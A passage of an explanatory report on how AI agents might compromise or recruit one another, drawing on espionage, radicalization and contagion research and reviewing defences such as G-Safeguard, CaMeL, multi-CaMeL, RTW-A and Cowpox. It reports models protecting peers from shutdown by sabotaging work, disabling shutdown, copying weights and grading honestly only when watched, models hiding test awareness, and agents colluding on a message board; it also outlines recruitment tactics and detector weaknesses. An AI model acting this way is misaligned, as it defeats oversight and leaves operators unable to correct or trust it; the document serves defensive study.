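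Other experiments give little support to the idea that models trust AIs more than people. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, split 64 agents into two arbitrary groups and had them divide points between pairs of recipients. The agents favoured their own group when everyone was an AI, but not when they were told that the other group consisted entirely of people.

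Researchers at the University of Zurich had models judge identical texts attributed to different sources. The university's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias* reports that the models were strongly biased against Chinese authors and generally trusted humans more than other AIs. This suggests that an AI label might make a message less persuasive, though models could respond differently to requests than to texts they are asked to judge.

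### Models that protect other models

An agent might also side with another AI by protecting it. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 machine learning conference paper from a team led by Dawn Song at Berkeley, tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers told each model about its past interactions with another model but never told it to protect that model.

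All eight models sometimes protected the other model from being shut down. They put deliberate errors in their work, disabled shutdown processes or copied the other model's weights elsewhere. The highest rate was 99 percent. The behaviour was more common when the other model had been cooperative, but it also occurred when the protecting model recognised the other as uncooperative.

Song told Fortune (2026) that the models learned about their peers from documents they read during their assigned tasks. In some cases, one model had to grade another. It pretended to grade accurately when it thought people were watching, then altered the scores or saved the other model's weights when it thought they weren't.

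According to Fortune, the researchers offered two explanations, "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents" or "something resembling AI solidarity". An aversion to harm might also lead a model to protect a person, so it need not involve a preference for AIs. Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by giving models the same task and history, but with a human colleague whose project was about to be cancelled. If models broke the rules as often for the human as for another AI, solidarity among AIs would not be needed to explain the behaviour.

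This is the strongest evidence of models siding with other AIs, and it comes from more recent models than most of the research on writing style. It does not show recruitment, because the threatened model did not have to ask for anything or have a harmful plan. The danger is greatest with defender agents that grade, monitor or shut down other AIs. A defender that protected a suspect AI would leave it free to compromise others, even if the defender never obeyed its instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol's sympathetic reading of the Hugging Face transcripts might be a milder form of the same tendency.

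### From taste to obedience

A model's preference for an AI's writing is weak evidence that the model will obey that AI. The models in Laurito and colleagues' experiment had to choose between two harmless options, neither of which broke a rule. A model acting as a reviewer could prefer an AI's clear prose to a person's and still refuse that AI's request to approve the use of stolen passwords.

A preference for AI writing also gives an adversarial agent little advantage over other agents, because they write like AIs too. If one agent urges an AI reviewer to approve a change and another urges it to refuse, the preference helps both about equally. It matters more when an agent's message competes with a person's, such as an engineer's warning not to trust that agent.

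This preference could also affect which texts an agent reads. An agent searching for instructions might open an AI-written page instead of a person's page on the same subject. If the AI-written page contained an injection, the preference would expose more agents to it without making any of them more likely to follow it. Because the models' preferences were so similar, an attacker could probably write one page that several of them would favour.

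Trust in an AI sender would be more dangerous, because it could affect whether an agent complies with a request it has read. But the one experiment that measured harmful actions changed the agent's role as well as the label. The experiments that changed only the label measured quiz answers, shares of points or opinions of texts.

### One request, two senders

A better experiment would combine the two approaches. Researchers would give a current agent an ordinary job, such as reviewing code, and send it a harmful request in the same words each time. They would vary only whether the sender was a person, another AI, a copy of the agent's own model or unidentified. They would measure what the agent did, not what it said it would do.

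The request would also have to arrive through the same channel each time. If the human's message came as a user instruction and the AI's as a tool result, a difference in compliance could reflect how much authority developers train models to give each channel. Researchers should also send harmless requests under the same labels, to check whether an agent that obeys AIs more often is just more cooperative with them in general.

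Such a test would need about 690 independent trials per label to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in compliance from 10 to 15 percent. The best current models may comply far less often. A rise from 1 to 1.5 percent would increase the reproduction number by the same proportion, but detecting it would take nearly 8,000 trials per label.

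## What espionage and radicalization suggest about turning a defender

Most experiments on persuasion between AI agents last for one conversation or one task. People often become spies or join violent movements over months or years, and researchers have studied such cases for decades. These cases suggest how a patient adversary might gradually persuade an agent that would refuse a single bad request, although some of what persuades people depends on life circumstances that AI agents don't have.

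### How intelligence services recruit

*An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, a 2013 article by Burkett in the CIA's journal, describes the six-step cycle that the agency's case officers learn for finding and managing spies. The officer first spots someone who could supply the information the service wants, then assesses whether that person has access to it and what might motivate them. During development, the officer builds a relationship and tries out small requests. The officer then makes the pitch, an open proposal to spy. A recruit who accepts gets training and regular secret meetings, known as handling. In the last step, the officer passes the spy to a colleague or ends the contact.

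Suppose an intelligence officer wants to recruit a defence official whose daughter hopes to study abroad. The officer meets him at a conference and offers advice on university applications. Weeks later, the officer asks for the ministry's internal telephone directory, which is nearly harmless but not public. By the time the officer asks for something secret, the official owes a favour and has already broken a rule.

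During the Cold War, intelligence officers came to explain spying by four motives: money, ideology, coercion and ego (MICE). Burkett thinks this list leads officers to look for weaknesses to exploit and to misread the spies they manage. Coerced spies tend to be resentful and do just enough to avoid punishment, so CIA training discourages coercion. Money can also be a misleading explanation. Pyotr Popov, a Soviet military intelligence officer, sold secrets to the CIA from 1953 to support a wife and a mistress, but Burkett believes he also spied because his case officer reminded him of his older brother.

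Burkett's alternative, RASCLS, comes from the psychologist Robert Cialdini's research on how salespeople, fundraisers and swindlers get people to comply.

| Principle | What people tend to do | How a case officer can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocation | Return favours | Help with a visa or a minor problem before asking for anything |
| Authority | Defer to status and expertise | Appear to represent a powerful organisation |
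| Scarcity | Want what they may soon lose | Present the offer as one that will not stay open |
| Commitment and consistency | Act in line with what they have already said or done | Ask for a telephone directory first and secrets later |
| Liking | Trust people who resemble and appreciate them | Find shared interests and become a confidant |
| Social proof | Copy others when unsure what to do | Mention other people who made the same choice |

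Two of these principles fit what happened among the agents that attacked Hugging Face. One reluctant agent apparently gave up its remaining budget after a peer asked it to honour a promise, and another set aside its objection because its peers were already taking part.

Experiments support Cialdini's principles, but Burkett uses past cases to support applying them in espionage. He gives no figures on how often officers succeed with either approach.

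### Evidence from spies who were caught

*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 Americans known from public sources to have committed espionage or closely related offences, and groups them by when they began. It is the fourth such report from PERSEREC, a US Defense Department research centre on personnel security.

| | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
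|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Volunteered | 51% | 64% | 59% |
| Stopped before passing anything on | 9% | 39% | 28% |
| Spied for five years or more | 37% | 26% | 18% |
| Only or main motive: money | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Only or main motive: divided loyalties | 22% | 18% | 35% |
| Only or main motive: disgruntlement | 17% | 7% | 15% |

"Divided loyalties" means putting another country or cause before the United States. The latest group includes more people who leaked to the press or broke export laws, which makes comparisons over time less certain.

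Of the 207 people whose route into espionage is known, 120 volunteered. Foreign intelligence services recruited only 57, and friends or relatives brought in most of the rest. The recruitment cycle therefore describes a minority of known cases, and an organisation that watched only for foreign recruiters would have missed most of these people. Similarly, most agents found the July message board themselves while looking for a way to pass their test.

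Coercion was the only or main motive for just five people, all of whom began spying before 1980. Smith and colleagues also found that threats did little to sway AI reviewers. But intelligence services may seldom coerce people because coerced spies serve them badly, so their rarity doesn't show that threats fail.

Herbig acknowledges that the data leave out spies who have not been caught or publicly identified. This could distort the comparison between volunteers and recruits. Volunteers often begin by contacting an embassy, and the FBI watches the embassies most likely to receive them. Many who volunteered in the 1980s were young servicemen who failed quickly. If volunteers are easier to catch than recruits, they make up a smaller share of all spies than of known ones.

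The fall in long spying careers, which Herbig calls heartening, may also be partly due to missing cases. A study that ended in 2015 could not include someone who began spying in 2010 and went undetected for twenty years.

People who refused a recruitment pitch are also missing from the data. The data can show what motivated those who became spies, but not what share of pitches succeeded, which is needed to estimate a human equivalent of the transmission rate.

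### Nearly nine years to catch Aldrich Ames

In 1985, Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer hoping to avoid bankruptcy, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington. According to Burkett, he meant to sell the Soviets information about suspected double agents once, for $50,000. Victor Cherkashin, the embassy's head of KGB counterintelligence, paid him, then told him the KGB could protect him only if it knew which of its own people might inform the CIA about him. Ames wrote down nearly every source the CIA had in the Soviet Union.

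This version comes from Cherkashin's memoir, so it may exaggerate his skill. But it illustrates how a volunteer can still need recruiting. Ames arrived with a limited plan, and Cherkashin expanded it without threatening him, by giving him a reason to see the KGB as his protector.

Ames began spying in April 1985, according to the Los Angeles Times editorial *Who Is Minding the Spyhouse?* (1994). The FBI arrested him almost nine years later, on 21 February 1994, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994). Another Los Angeles Times editorial, *Underlining a Monumental CIA Snafu*, says his spying compromised more than 100 operations and left at least 10 intelligence sources dead.

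Ames showed obvious warning signs. He was often drunk at work, and on a salary below $70,000 he bought a house for more than $500,000 in cash and drove a $40,000 Jaguar to the office. He still passed his polygraph tests. Graves (2026), in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, compares him with Robert Hanssen, an FBI counterintelligence officer who spied for Moscow for over two decades. Investigators eventually caught Ames through his finances, reports from sources and an interagency inquiry, but identified Hanssen only after obtaining evidence from a Russian source. Graves concludes that an insider who understands how an organisation checks its staff can control what those checks reveal.

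Two famous failures to catch a spy can't show how long detection usually takes, and many of the spies in Herbig's data never passed anything on. But a recovery rate depends on somebody noticing, and these two men remained trusted while their colleagues were looking for a traitor.

### Opinion and action in radicalization

Radicalization is the process by which people come to support or take part in political violence. In *Understanding Political Radicalization* (2017), the psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko argue that support and participation are separate, and they represent each with a pyramid. The opinion pyramid rises from people indifferent to a cause, through sympathisers and people who think violence is justified, to those who feel a personal duty to take part in the violence. The action pyramid rises from the inactive, through legal activists and people who break the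 law for the cause, to terrorists.

A person's place in the opinion pyramid is a poor predictor of their place in the action pyramid. Most people with radical opinions never do anything violent, and some people join violent groups before they hold the group's beliefs. McCauley and Moskalenko's earlier paper, *Mechanisms of Political Radicalization* (2008), describes several routes that don't begin with ideology. Someone may join because a friend or relative already belongs, or take a series of small steps that each make the next seem natural. Groups can also radicalize their members, because discussion among like-minded people tends to make opinions more extreme, and isolation and danger make members depend on one another.

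This separation suggests that monitoring AI agents by their opinions could go wrong in two ways. An agent that expresses sympathy for another AI, or agrees that a rule is unfair, may be no more likely to break a rule, so treating such statements as signs of compromise would produce many false alarms. An agent can also take part in an attack without holding any unusual opinion. Nearly all the agents sampled in the Hugging Face investigation gave reasons related to passing their test, so a questionnaire about their loyalties might have found nothing wrong.

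The human psychology transfers less easily to AI agents. McCauley and Moskalenko's routes to radicalization involve love, fear and grievance, and nobody has shown that agents have these or that they would have the same effects. A series of small steps seems more likely to work on an agent, because its earlier actions remain in its context and could make the next one look consistent with them.

### Ideas that need more than one source

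A disease can pass through a single contact, but Damon Centola and Michael Macy argued in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (2007) that people often want to see several others adopt a risky or costly behaviour before they do. They called this complex contagion. Several adopters can make a behaviour seem more credible and legitimate, and some behaviours, such as joining a strike, also work better when more people take part.

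Suppose two people have joined a secret effort and each invites all their contacts who haven't. If they are strangers with five contacts each and none in common, ten people receive one invitation each. If they belong to the same close team and have only four other colleagues, those four people receive two invitations each. Suppose also that a single invitation succeeds 5 percent of the time. How many of the four join then depends on whether the second invitation is another independent attempt or makes the first more convincing.

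| Effect of a second invitation | New members from ten people invited once | New members from four people invited twice |
|---|---|---|
| Another independent 5 percent chance | 0.5 | 0.39 |
| Raises the total chance to 50 percent | 0.5 | 2.0 |

In the first case, the close team slows the spread because the second invitation goes to someone already invited. In the second case, the same overlap makes the effort grow four times as fast.

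Distant links have the opposite effect. In a strict version, nobody joins until two of their contacts have. A single link to another team could spread a disease but not membership, because the person at the far end hears from only one member. Spreading to the new team takes at least three links: two to convince the first person there, and one to a second person, who then also hears from the first. Everyone else in that team then has two contacts who have joined.

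Centola tested the idea in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment* (2010) by assigning 1,528 people to artificial networks and tracking who signed up for a health forum. About 54 percent of people in clustered networks joined, compared with 38 percent in random ones. Signing up for a forum is much less risky than joining a conspiracy, but the result shows the effect exists outside a simulation.

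If AI agents respond to persuasion in this way, limiting the links between teams would hinder recruitment more than it would hinder a prompt worm, which can spread through a single link. A shared message board would remove that protection, because each newcomer can see hundreds of participants at once. An adversary could also fake the extra sources. Anyone could post under any name on the July board, so one agent could have posed as several.

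Whether AI agents need several sources is still unknown. Soffer and colleagues found that models sometimes adopt a wrong answer shared by seven peers, but they didn't measure how the effect grew from one peer to two or three.

### An insider with no debts or family

Some security specialists already treat AI systems as possible insiders. Paul Martin, who formerly headed the British government body that advises on protective security, and Sarah Mercer, an AI researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, do so in *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025). They define a human insider as a person who is given access to something valuable and misuses it in ways that could do harm, and note that the definition still works if "entity" replaces "person". They observe that most known human insiders turned after joining their organisation, and think a trusted AI could likewise change after deployment, because of new data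 or instructions planted by an attacker.

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) goes further and calls the risk from AI models in sensitive government work "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. This is reasonable as a description of possible harm, since a model with access to classified files could leak or sabotage them much as an employee could. But the way an adversary would turn a model differs greatly from the way they would turn an employee.

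Graves points out that AI models don't betray anyone for the MICE motives. Martin and Mercer likewise find no direct equivalent of large debts or criminal associates. The closest analogues they suggest are flawed training data and the values a model acquires in later training. The July incident suggests that a task the agent can't complete honestly may be another. Like an official who can't pay a debt, an agent that can't pass a test is under pressure that someone else could offer to relieve. An adversary looking for recruits would therefore have good reason to start with agents stuck on impossible tasks.

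The recruitment cycle also depends on the target remembering earlier meetings, because favours and friendship build up over time. If an AI agent's context is cleared each night, an adversary would have to start again each day or maintain the relationship through the agent's memory files. Long tasks reduce this protection. Some of the July agents worked for days, which gave their peers plenty of time for requests and appeals.

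Recruiting is less risky when the target can be copied. Wartime instructions for American intelligence officers, which Burkett reproduces, advised them to leave themselves a way out if the target refused, because a loyal official might report the approach. An adversary that practises on private copies of an AI avoids that risk. A pitch that works on one copy may also work on the rest, whereas the argument that won Ames over would not have turned the rest of the CIA, because his motives were particular to him.

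Defenders can use copies too. If they suspect that a colleague's message turned an agent, they can restore the agent to its state before the message arrived, run it many times with and without the message, and compare what it does. Investigators could not rerun Ames's visit to the embassy in this way. Defenders can also question one copy aggressively without harming their working relationship with another. Graves notes that researchers can now partly translate a model's internal activity into ordinary language.

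Even unlimited questioning may not reveal how a model behaves when it isn't being tested. When Anthropic applied this kind of translation to Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, it found signs that both models suspected a test more often than they acknowledged in writing. A model that recognises an interview can behave well for the interviewer, as Ames did on the polygraph, and repeating the question would then only produce more misleading answers. Internal evidence helps because it is harder for the model to control, but Graves cautions that the translation is only partial.

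The comparison with people can also reveal gaps in planning. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes how reviewers checked one safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, against official British guidance on insider risk. The case assumed that the AI was misaligned and relied on monitoring to catch it. The reviewers were surprised that the case ignored two possibilities familiar from human cases: the AI might influence employees or give an outside attacker access to the company's systems.

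### Which remedies carry over

Organisations protect themselves against insiders partly by choosing trustworthy people and partly by limiting what an untrustworthy one could do. The second method transfers better to AI agents because it doesn't depend on the insider's motives.

Intelligence services divide secrets into compartments, so that each employee sees only what their job requires. Ames could betray so many people because he knew about so many. Administrators can apply the same rule to AI agents by defining their access file by file. But Martin and Mercer observe that organisations deploy AI to work through more information than people can, so agents tend to get wide access. An agent could also gain access gradually by persuading a manager that it can't finish its work without more.

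A two-person rule requires two people to approve a dangerous action, so an adversary has to turn both. This works well only if the two are unlikely to fail together. Suppose an adversary has a 1 percent chance of turning one reviewer. It would turn two independent reviewers once in 10,000 attempts. If the reviewers are copies of the same model, and whatever turns the first also turns the second half the time, it would succeed once in 200. Martin and Mercer suggest having models from different vendors check one another, which should help, although models trained on similar data may still share weaknesses. For the few actions that could do irreversible damage, a person is a more independent second reviewer than another model.

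Vetting changes more when it is applied to a model. Checks on identity, criminal records and finances don't directly apply, though Martin and Mercer compare a model card, the developer's description of a model's purpose and test results, to a CV. They also imagine a body such as the UK's AI Security Institute keeping records of AI wrongdoing. Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing each model under adversarial conditions that match its intended job. A tester can run thousands of simulated pitches, which no employer could do to an applicant. If 3,000 independent pitches all fail, the true success rate is probably below 0.1 percent. At that rate, up to 100 of 100,000 agents could still be turned if each received such a pitch, and real adversaries would look for approaches the testers hadn't tried.

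One round of testing can cover every copy of a model, but the results go out of date when the developer updates the model or the organisation gives it new tools. Graves therefore recommends repeated checks, like the periodic reinvestigation of staff with security clearances. She also wants agencies to plan for damage assessment. Repairing an AI that has distorted intelligence analysis is not enough, because officials may already have acted on its conclusions. To work out which judgements to reopen, agencies need records of what the AI read and which documents it helped write.

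AI agents may need a safe way to report concerns even more than people do. Organisations let staff raise concerns about a colleague confidentially because people fear retaliation or hesitate to betray a friend. An agent has no career to protect, but no agent on the July board alerted a human, and some that considered it saw no easy way to do so. A simple reporting tool and an instruction to use it would remove that obstacle. Reports would need to go to someone authorised to see the material, since Pistillo and colleagues class a model's unauthorised whistleblowing as a possible leak. Adversarial agents could also flood the tool with false accusations against loyal agents.

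Deterrence by punishment mostly doesn't carry over from human spies to AIs. Prison deters some people from spying, but there is no established way to hold an AI accountable, and threatening one with deletion might give it a reason to hide. Martin and Mercer would instead deter the outside attackers by convincing them that attempts to recruit an AI will fail and become public.

A doubled agent is a spy who pretends to keep working for one side while serving the other. Counterintelligence services use doubled agents to learn what the enemy wants and to feed it false information. Counterintelligence officers also pose as recruiters. Herbig describes a man who sold sensitive military satellite data to an undercover FBI officer he thought represented China.

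Both methods could suit AI defenders. An operator who finds a compromised agent could study a copy of it in isolation to learn what it does next. The operator could also place a loyal agent among suspected conspirators, with instructions to play along and report back. A human double agent risks discovery for years, but defenders can restore an AI double agent to a clean state after every contact, which gives the conspirators little time to win it over.

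They would have to remove its memory of the contact as well, and that memory might be what made it convincing. The double would also have to lie well and appear to help with an attack, which developers are trying to train their models not to do. If it refused every harmful request, the conspirators could easily expose it by asking it to do something harmful.

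## Can quarantine, message sanitization and provenance contain an outbreak?

Limiting what each agent can do reduces the damage from a compromised one, but may not stop it from compromising others. To contain an outbreak, defenders must lower the reproduction number, which is the product of the number of agents a compromised agent contacts per round, the chance that a contact passes the compromise on, and the number of rounds before someone isolates or restores the agent.

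Quarantine reduces contact between agents. Message sanitization filters or rewrites what agents send one another, which lowers the chance of transmission. Provenance, a verifiable record of who wrote a message and which texts it draws on, can also lower that chance, and it helps defenders find compromised agents sooner.

Because the quantities multiply, no single defence has to be very strong. The worked example for Agent Smith had a reproduction number of 4. Cutting each of the three quantities by 40 percent would reduce it to 4 × 0.6<sup>3</sup>, or 0.86, and the outbreak would die out.

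### Finding compromised agents from their messages

*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looks for compromised agents by analysing the whole network of conversations instead of single messages. After each round, it draws a graph in which every agent is a point and every exchange of messages is a link. A graph neural network then estimates the probability that each agent is compromised, based partly on the agent's neighbours in the graph. G-Safeguard removes the outgoing links of the agents it flags, so in the next round they can receive messages but not send any.

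The researchers trained the detector on conversations among agents running GPT-4o-mini, some of which had orders to spread false information. They then tested it on five models from 2024 and on several network layouts. In one test, agents running DeepSeek-V3 answered common-sense questions in a star-shaped network. At the start, about 25 percent gave wrong or malicious answers. After three rounds, the share was 74 percent without the defence and 29 percent with it.

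A detector trained on groups of eight agents also worked on larger ones. After three rounds in a group of 65 agents, 51 percent were misbehaving without the defence and 12 percent with it. In a group of 80, the figures were 23 and 2 percent.

But when the attack came through a tool's output and the agents ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku, more agents misbehaved with the defence than without it in all four layouts. Wang and colleagues also point out that the detector acts only after some agents are compromised. Their main experiments didn't include an attacker who knew about the detector and adapted to it, so the results are weak evidence of how well the defence would work against a determined adversary.

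Other systems monitor how conversations develop over time. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes one called GUARDIAN, which flags unsafe patterns of collaboration, such as escalation or collusion.

### The cost of false alarms

Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents, of which 10 are infected. Its detector flags 95 percent of infected agents and 2 percent of healthy ones. If the company quarantined every agent flagged in one check, it would isolate 9 or 10 infected agents and about 200 healthy ones.

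| Infected agents out of 10,000 | Infected agents flagged | Healthy agents flagged | Share of flagged agents that are infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 200 | 5% |
| 100 | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 180 | 84% |

An alarm is therefore least trustworthy early in an outbreak, when isolating agents would do the most good. If a person spent 15 minutes on each flagged agent, the first check would take about 52 hours. The isolated agents would also include some reviewers and monitors, which the company needs most during an attack.

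Repeated checks make false alarms more likely. If the company checked every hour and the errors were independent, a healthy agent would have a 38 percent chance of at least one false alarm per day.

The company could isolate only agents that also fail a second, independent test. If that test has the same error rates as the first, this would cut the number of healthy agents isolated from 200 to 4 and still catch 9 of the 10 infected ones on average. But the chance of catching all 10 would fall from 60 to 36 percent, and a single missed agent can restart the outbreak.

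A detector can stop an outbreak without catching every infected agent at once. In the Agent Smith example, raising the recovery rate from 0.1 to 0.4 per round would stop the spread, and isolating one in three infected agents each round has the same effect. A company could therefore set its detector to flag only the clearest cases, which would greatly reduce false alarms. This works if the detector misses agents by chance and catches them a round or two later, but not if it misses the same attack every time.

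A manager agent can also limit a compromised agent's influence without isolating any agent. In *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, Wang, Chen and Gong (2026) have several agents do the same task, and the manager picks the answer closest in meaning to a large enough group of the others. They report that this rule held against adaptive attackers, who designed false answers specifically to beat it, while attacks on existing ways of combining answers succeeded up to 100 percent of the time.

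The method assumes that most agents in the group are honest, so it is most useful before an outbreak has spread widely. If each of five agents independently has a 10 percent chance of being compromised, an adversary has a less than 1 percent chance of controlling a majority, but the chance is 10 percent if the agents are copies and the same attack would compromise all five.

### Cleaning messages

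*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reviews several ways a company can try to clean messages before other agents read them. DataFilter is a separate model that reads the user's request alongside the untrusted text and deletes any instructions that don't belong. Other programs inspect a message repeatedly and rewrite or mask suspicious parts. Lighter methods leave the words in place. Spotlighting marks or encodes untrusted text so that the model can recognise it, and sandwich prompting repeats the user's task after that text.

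Peters-Gill and colleagues note that these methods generally depend on a model's learned behaviour and so offer no hard guarantee. Free text between agents is particularly hard to sanitize because legitimate messages are also full of instructions. For example, a reviewer should probably comply when a coding agent writes "please run the tests again". A filter that removed every instruction would prevent agents from working together, and one that removed only illegitimate instructions would need information about who may ask for what.

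Paraphrasing avoids that judgement by rewriting every message. This should disrupt attacks that depend on exact wording, although Zha and Wang designed their worm to withstand rewording. Paraphrasing also loses details that honest agents need, such as a line number or an error code.

Fixed message formats are stricter. The coding agent might have to fill in a form with the name of the changed file, the test result and a severity from 1 to 5. A number from 1 to 5 is too short to carry a worm. The entries can still be false, so the reviewer should get the test result from the test program rather than from the coding agent. The form also excludes anything its designer didn't foresee, such as a warning that the test itself is broken. A comments box would make room for that warning, but it could also carry a worm.

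### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL, which limits the consequences if a model obeys malicious text. It builds on a design by Willison that splits an agent into two models, one that plans and one that reads untrusted text. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), CaMeL adds a system that records where each piece of data came from and who may read it.

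Suppose a user asks the code reviewer to check the button change and approve it if it passes its test.

1. The planning model reads only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the colleague's note, finds the name of the changed file, runs the test and approves the change if the test passes.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program and operates the tools.
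3. When the program needs the file name, a quarantined model reads the note and returns the name. This model has no tools.
4. The interpreter labels the name with its source and permitted readers.
5. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks these labels against the company's security policies.

If the note contains a false rule that colour changes need no test, the quarantined model may accept it. But the planning model never receives the rule, so the test stays in the program. The note might still produce the wrong file name, and the policies exist for such cases. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes a policy that stops an agent from emailing a confidential document to an unauthorised address, even if the address came from a poisoned source.

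CaMeL gives finer control than a sandbox. Sandboxing stopped *AgentWorm* completely in tests, but a sandbox that permits email lets harmful emails through along with useful ones. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends using the two together, since CaMeL checks where the data in each action came from. CaMeL also requires no change to the model, so a company can use it with a model whose weights are private.

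Agents complete fewer tasks under CaMeL, though Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the loss on AgentDojo, a standard test of agents under injection attack, as comparatively modest. Some tasks are impossible under the design because their steps are in the untrusted text, and much delegated work takes roughly this form. If a user says "do whatever the colleague's note asks", the planner can't write a program without reading the note.

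The tracking has gaps too. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that CaMeL has no proof that it follows every flow of information, and identifies cases where it doesn't. Tracking is difficult partly because untrusted text can influence an outcome without appearing in it. For example, a note can determine whether a program sends "yes" or "no" even though neither word is copied from the note. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows that labels need to track such choices as well as copied data. CaMeL has a strict mode designed to do this.

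### From one protected agent to a protected team

Protecting each agent with CaMeL does not automatically protect a team. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three such agents, all running GPT-5.2, one of which assigned tasks to the other two. Each agent treated material from its own tools as untrusted. But when the coordinating agent included some of that material in a task, the agent given the task received it as an instruction from its user. An injection in a database could therefore change what the last agent did, even though all three followed their own rules.

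Multi-CaMeL, a proposed defense, gives agents two channels, one for trusted instructions and one for data from untrusted sources. Only the trusted instructions reach the receiving agent's planner.

The researchers compared the designs on a set of multi-agent tasks with five models. Attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent when each agent had its own CaMeL and 0.0 percent with multi-CaMeL. The separate channel mattered mainly for attacks that cross from one agent to the next. Agents completed fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL, but the loss was smaller for more capable models and modest for the strongest. The researchers switched off all optional security policies, so these figures measure only the protection from separating plans and data.

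The design suits teams with a clear chain of command. It assumes that the agent giving a task is entitled to give it, so it offers no protection if that agent is compromised. If the agents are equals, as on a shared message board, no agent's message would count as a trusted instruction, and every post would have to go through the data channel.

### What a signature proves

Provenance usually starts with signed messages, which the July agents also used. A valid signature proves that the message came from someone with the sender's private key and that nobody changed it on the way.

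A valid signature does not prove that the sender is uncompromised. If a coding agent reads a malicious web page and starts following its instructions, the agent still has its private key, so its next note to a reviewer will carry a valid signature.

Signatures still help by stopping one agent from posing as several, which matters if agents are more easily persuaded when many others seem to agree. They also make an outbreak easier to trace. If the company discovers at three o'clock that the coding agent is compromised, it can cancel that agent's key and find every message the agent has signed since noon.

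Tracing also reduces false alarms. Suppose the agent wrote to 12 colleagues and infected four of them. Checking only those 12 with the earlier detector would, on average, catch 3.8 infected agents and wrongly flag 0.16 healthy ones. Checking all 10,000 agents would wrongly flag about 200.

BlockA2A, another system described in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity*, combines verified identities, tamper-resistant logs and a way to withdraw an agent's access. It is meant for agents from different organisations, which have no common administrator to provide these controls.

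A signature identifies the last sender, but a message may contain material from many sources. Suppose the coding agent summarises a web page in its note. A record of the note's sources would list both the agent and the page, and the reviewer's software could give the note only as much authority as its least trusted source. The software has to keep these source labels outside the text because a model can ignore a label in its context, as Ye and colleagues found.

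If text is labeled untrusted whenever an untrusted source has influenced it, almost all text soon carries the label. After an agent reads one web page in the morning, everything it writes for the rest of the day may be labeled untrusted. The company then has to restart agents often or decide who may remove a label.

### Blocking text that returns from memory

Zha and Wang designed RTW-A, a defence based on this kind of labelling, to stop the worms they had built. The worms worked in three steps. An agent saved untrusted text in a file, the software later loaded the file into an agent's context, and that agent then did something risky, such as messaging a colleague. Blocking any step stops the worm, and RTW-A blocks a different step for each kind of file.

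- **Configuration files** that set an agent's identity and rules are locked while it runs. Only an administrator can change them, through a signed update.
- **Ordinary working files** remain writable. Once a file contains untrusted text, an agent that can take risky actions may no longer load it. A conventional program can still check the file and return a short result, such as an error code.
- **Memories** go into a waiting area first. Software moves a memory into the trusted store only if it fits a fixed format and meets limits on its source, scope, authority and lifetime. The model can suggest a memory but can't approve it.
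- **Messages and web pages** from outside can be read at any time, but reading one costs the agent its risky powers. It can still summarise or analyse the text. Sending messages to other agents, running commands and changing trusted memory are blocked or need approval until its context is cleared or an outside check removes the label.

Zha and Wang prove that no worm can complete the sequence if four assumptions hold. The software must control every relevant read and every risky action, and it must have a record of which files were clean at the start. Labels must survive restarts, and the model must never be able to clear a label itself. The proof does not depend on the model detecting an attack, which is a major advantage over filters. But many agent frameworks give programs direct access to files, so the first assumption would fail there without extra controls from the operating system.

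The researchers tested RTW-A on one framework, where it blocked every attack they had demonstrated. They did not test it against attacks designed to defeat it, and they have postponed publishing how much it slows agents down.

They also report that ordinary work was not disrupted, but this may not hold for closely connected teams of agents. An agent that reviews code reads untrusted notes all day, and under the last rule, each note would stop it from sending its verdict to another agent without approval. Fixed formats could reduce the problem, because an outside program can check a completed form and clear its label. Otherwise people would have to approve many routine messages and might stop reading them carefully.

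### Spreading a cure

A defender can also fight an outbreak through the channels that spread it. *Cowpox* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this in the Agent Smith simulation, where an infectious picture spreads because agents' retrieval software keeps selecting it.

One defense gives a few agents a detector that looks for harmful output. When one of these agents finds the infectious picture, it creates a harmless one that the retrieval software ranks slightly higher. Infected agents that receive the harmless picture begin selecting it instead and pass it on in their normal chats. Healthy agents that receive it are protected until newer pictures push it out of their albums. This lowers the transmission rate and raises the recovery rate, and it works on agents the defender doesn't control.

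With 4 such agents in a population of 128, the results for one version of the attack were as follows.

| | Without Cowpox | With Cowpox |
|---|---|---|
| Highest share infected at one time | 99% | 74% |
| Share infected in round 32 | 86% | 55% |
| Share infected in round 50 | 94% | 3% |
| Ever infected by round 32 | 100% | 91% |

Cowpox ended the outbreak, but too late to protect most agents. With four randomly placed detectors, the picture would on average reach about 25 other agents before it reached a detector. With 16 detectors, the peak infection rate fell to about 40 percent. If infected agents had been stealing data, even a short infection could have done lasting damage.

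The detector was the same small model that the agents used, and it classified only 85 percent of outputs correctly on a single reading. That accuracy was enough because each detector encountered the infectious picture repeatedly and had several chances to catch it.

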